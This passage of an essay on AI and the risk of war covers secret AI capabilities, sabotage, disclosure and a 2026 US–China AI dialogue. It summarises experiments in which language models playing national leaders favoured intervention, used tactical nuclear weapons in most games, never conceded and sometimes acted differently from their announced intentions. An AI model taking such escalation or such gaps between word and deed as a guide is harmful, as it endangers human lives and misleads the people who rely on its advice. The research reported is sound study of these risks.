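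But Rendall and colleagues don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a government might do so again if it saw that its rival's AI was improving itself very quickly. Fearon would answer that there is no need to panic because even such a rival could not escape nuclear retaliation, but this can reassure only leaders who believe it.

Secrecy about an AI lead makes mutual optimism more likely, because mutual optimism requires that a rival not see the other side's advantage. It makes sabotage less likely, because a rival sabotages a project only if it sees an advantage coming or imagines one. If the rival knows that a project exists but not how advanced it is, it may attack too early out of fear or wait too long out of complacency.

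Fear and optimism could also combine. Before a government that fears falling behind sabotages a rival, it has to believe that the sabotage will work and that the rival won't retaliate. Having a secret AI capability could encourage that belief. Suppose Norland's cyber unit has a new AI system that performs well in exercises, and its commander promises to cripple Sudland's data centres without leaving evidence. Norland's leaders already want to act because they are afraid, and now they believe they can, because they are too optimistic about a weapon nobody has used in a real attack. This seems more plausible than two leaders each expecting a secret AI system to win a major war, because only one government has to be wrong and the operation looks small enough to try.

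Mueller describes three approaches to preventing such attacks: protecting the AI programme, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival. These approaches can conflict. Hiding and hardening data centres protects them but also denies the rival information that might reassure it. A threat of retaliation is weak if the attacker thinks nobody will be able to prove who attacked.

Rendall and colleagues favour restraint. They see little sign yet that China is racing towards superintelligence, and they want the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with others, without provoking a race. Restraint would reduce a rival's fear of being overtaken if the rival could observe that restraint. It would do less to resolve disagreements about present strength, because a country that has slowed its research may still be hiding what it has already built.

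### Whether AI advisers would help

Leaders may soon ask AI systems how a war would go. In principle, this could correct false optimism, because an AI system has no career to protect and no national pride. Kreps hopes that AGI could help governments foresee how others would interpret their actions. She adds that if two rivals used similar systems, their forecasts might converge. In the bargaining model, this would bring them closer to a common prior. But each government would still give its system its own secret information, so the forecasts could differ for the same reason that two rational governments' estimates differ today.

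Fearon is more sceptical about forecasts of war. An AI system can learn to predict the weather because it can check millions of predictions against what happened, but no such record exists for wars between nuclear powers. It would therefore be hard to tell whether an AI's forecast was better than a general's or just more persuasive. Rendall and colleagues cite the scholar James Johnson's warning that systems trained on human data will inherit the biases of states and designers.

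A good adviser can also make its users perform worse. Horowitz describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. People with the aid missed problems that it did not report, and sometimes followed its advice when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. People without the aid did better. A leader who relied on an excellent AI adviser might likewise stop looking for its mistakes.

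Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, tested what makes AI models more likely to recommend war. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to imagine leading a nuclear-armed power and to say, from 0 to 100, whether it would order a military intervention. He wrote five scenarios, including a war over a self-governing island and a humanitarian intervention. In each, he varied seven facts, such as the expected casualties and the level of support at home, and ran every combination 100 times, which gave 64,000 answers.

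The average score for willingness to intervene was about 35. Raising the probability of quick victory from at most 30 per cent to at least 70 per cent added about 23 points, and strong domestic support added about 26. Heavy casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered the score by roughly 5 to 10 points. A closing window of opportunity made little difference in most scenarios. Four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also mostly gave the greatest weight to the probability of victory and domestic support, but their average scores ranged from about 2 to 39. Oddly, the scores from one of these models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were lower when victory was more likely.

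In these tests, the experimenter gave the model an estimate of the chance of victory. If an overconfident general had supplied the estimate, a model that responded like GPT-4o mini would have recommended attacking on the basis of his optimism. The experiment does not show whether a model given the underlying evidence would question the estimate. All five models are well out of date.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, pitted three newer models against each other in simulated crises between two nuclear-armed states. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Their options ranged from complete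 surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the affected player knew it was an accident.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's attacks into it. No model ever chose any of the eight options that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, even when it was losing badly.

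GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its rivals had come to expect restraint and did not foresee that it would escalate when it was about to lose. In one game, Claude had a large lead in territory with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons for fear of Gemini's "95% nuclear superiority", just before GPT-5.2 used them.

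These errors are optimistic, but they concern a rival's willingness to escalate more than relative strength. Payne scored forecasts of the opponent's next action, not of each side's chance of winning, so they cannot be added up to measure mutual optimism. Identifying their own weaknesses did not restrain the models. In one game, Claude wrote that its analytical approach might make it overconfident about controlling nuclear escalation, and on the same turn it escalated to threatening a strategic strike.

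Deadlines mattered far more in Payne's games than a closing window did in Chupilkin's scenarios. The two are not equivalent, because Chupilkin added one line to a description, while players in Payne's games lost if they ran out of time. Payne also notes that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from the rest of the story. Most conditions had three games per pairing, so a few different results would change the win rates considerably.

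Neither experiment shows how human leaders would behave. The models had no country, family or life to lose, and Payne's models played leaders, not advisers. A president could reject a model's recommendation to use nuclear weapons, or ask for AI advice only after making up his mind. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and more sensitive to how the scenario was described.

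Researchers could test this more directly by giving some officials an AI adviser and others none, asking both groups for the chances of victory, defeat and stalemate, and comparing the groups' calibration. Friedman's survey of officials shows that calibration can practically be scored on questions whose answers are known. For wars, researchers would need past cases that neither the officials nor the model recognised.

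### When disclosure helps and when it hurts

A state that reveals a finished weapon can persuade a rival to settle, but revealing an unfinished one can provoke an attack. A rising state may be able to prevent that attack by revealing both kinds of weapon at once. In the two-period example, a declining state attacked only if it expected its chance of winning to fall by more than its present chance of losing plus the total cost of the war.

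Suppose that Norland has a 0.8 chance of beating Sudland today and expects that chance to last. War would have a total cost of 0.20, so Norland has no reason to attack. Sudland then reveals that it is training an AI system that will cut Norland's chance to 0.2 in the next period. The fall of 0.6 is larger than 0.2 + 0.2, so Norland attacks before the system is ready.

Now suppose that Sudland also has a finished AI system that Norland doesn't know about, and that Norland's true chance of winning today is only 0.6. If Sudland reveals both systems, Norland expects its chance to fall by 0.4. This is less than 0.4 + 0.2, so Norland keeps the peace. Learning about the finished system makes war less attractive to Norland, so learning about the future one is no longer enough to make it start a war. A rising state that wants to reassure a rival should therefore show what it can already do before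 anyone discovers what it is building, as long as this does not let the rival neutralise the capability it reveals.

A treaty or a fleet is evidence of a country's present strength, but a new AI model is also evidence of how good the next one will be. When a country publishes a large improvement on an AI test, its rival learns that it misjudged the country's current abilities, and may at the same time become more afraid of what the country will be able to do next year. The announcement could make a rival government either more willing to settle or more eager to strike, depending on how strong that government had thought it was.

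Governments could instead disclose things that reveal little about future strength. Brundage suggests accounting for how large stocks of AI chips are used, to reduce "dark compute", his term for computing power whose use outsiders cannot explain. He doubts that signals visible from outside could show whether chips are doing civilian or military work, so inspectors would need some access to the sites. In another paper in the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control would require too much access to military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that would make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Such standards might calm fears that every data centre is a weapons project, but they would do little to correct optimism about a war because they would not show a rival how well the military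 systems work.

### What the American–Chinese dialogue has produced

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after President Xi visited Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. Washington calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing calls it AI, but the commitments are nearly identical. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

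In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the work had begun. He said the two governments were still establishing the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that they agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes. China's official news agency said only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI stayed under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Bessent also said that Washington intends to keep restricting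 sales of advanced AI chips to China.

These public commitments mostly address accidents. A channel for incidents could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack, and human control could slow down a crisis. Neither would help Washington or Beijing judge how strong the other is. The planned exchange of testing methods is the most relevant to mutual optimism. If American and Chinese officials agreed on what a test result means, they would have one less reason to disagree about relative strength, even if each side kept its best models secret. But an agreed test can correct a rival's estimate only if the governments run it on their military AI and share some of the results, and neither has publicly promised to do so.
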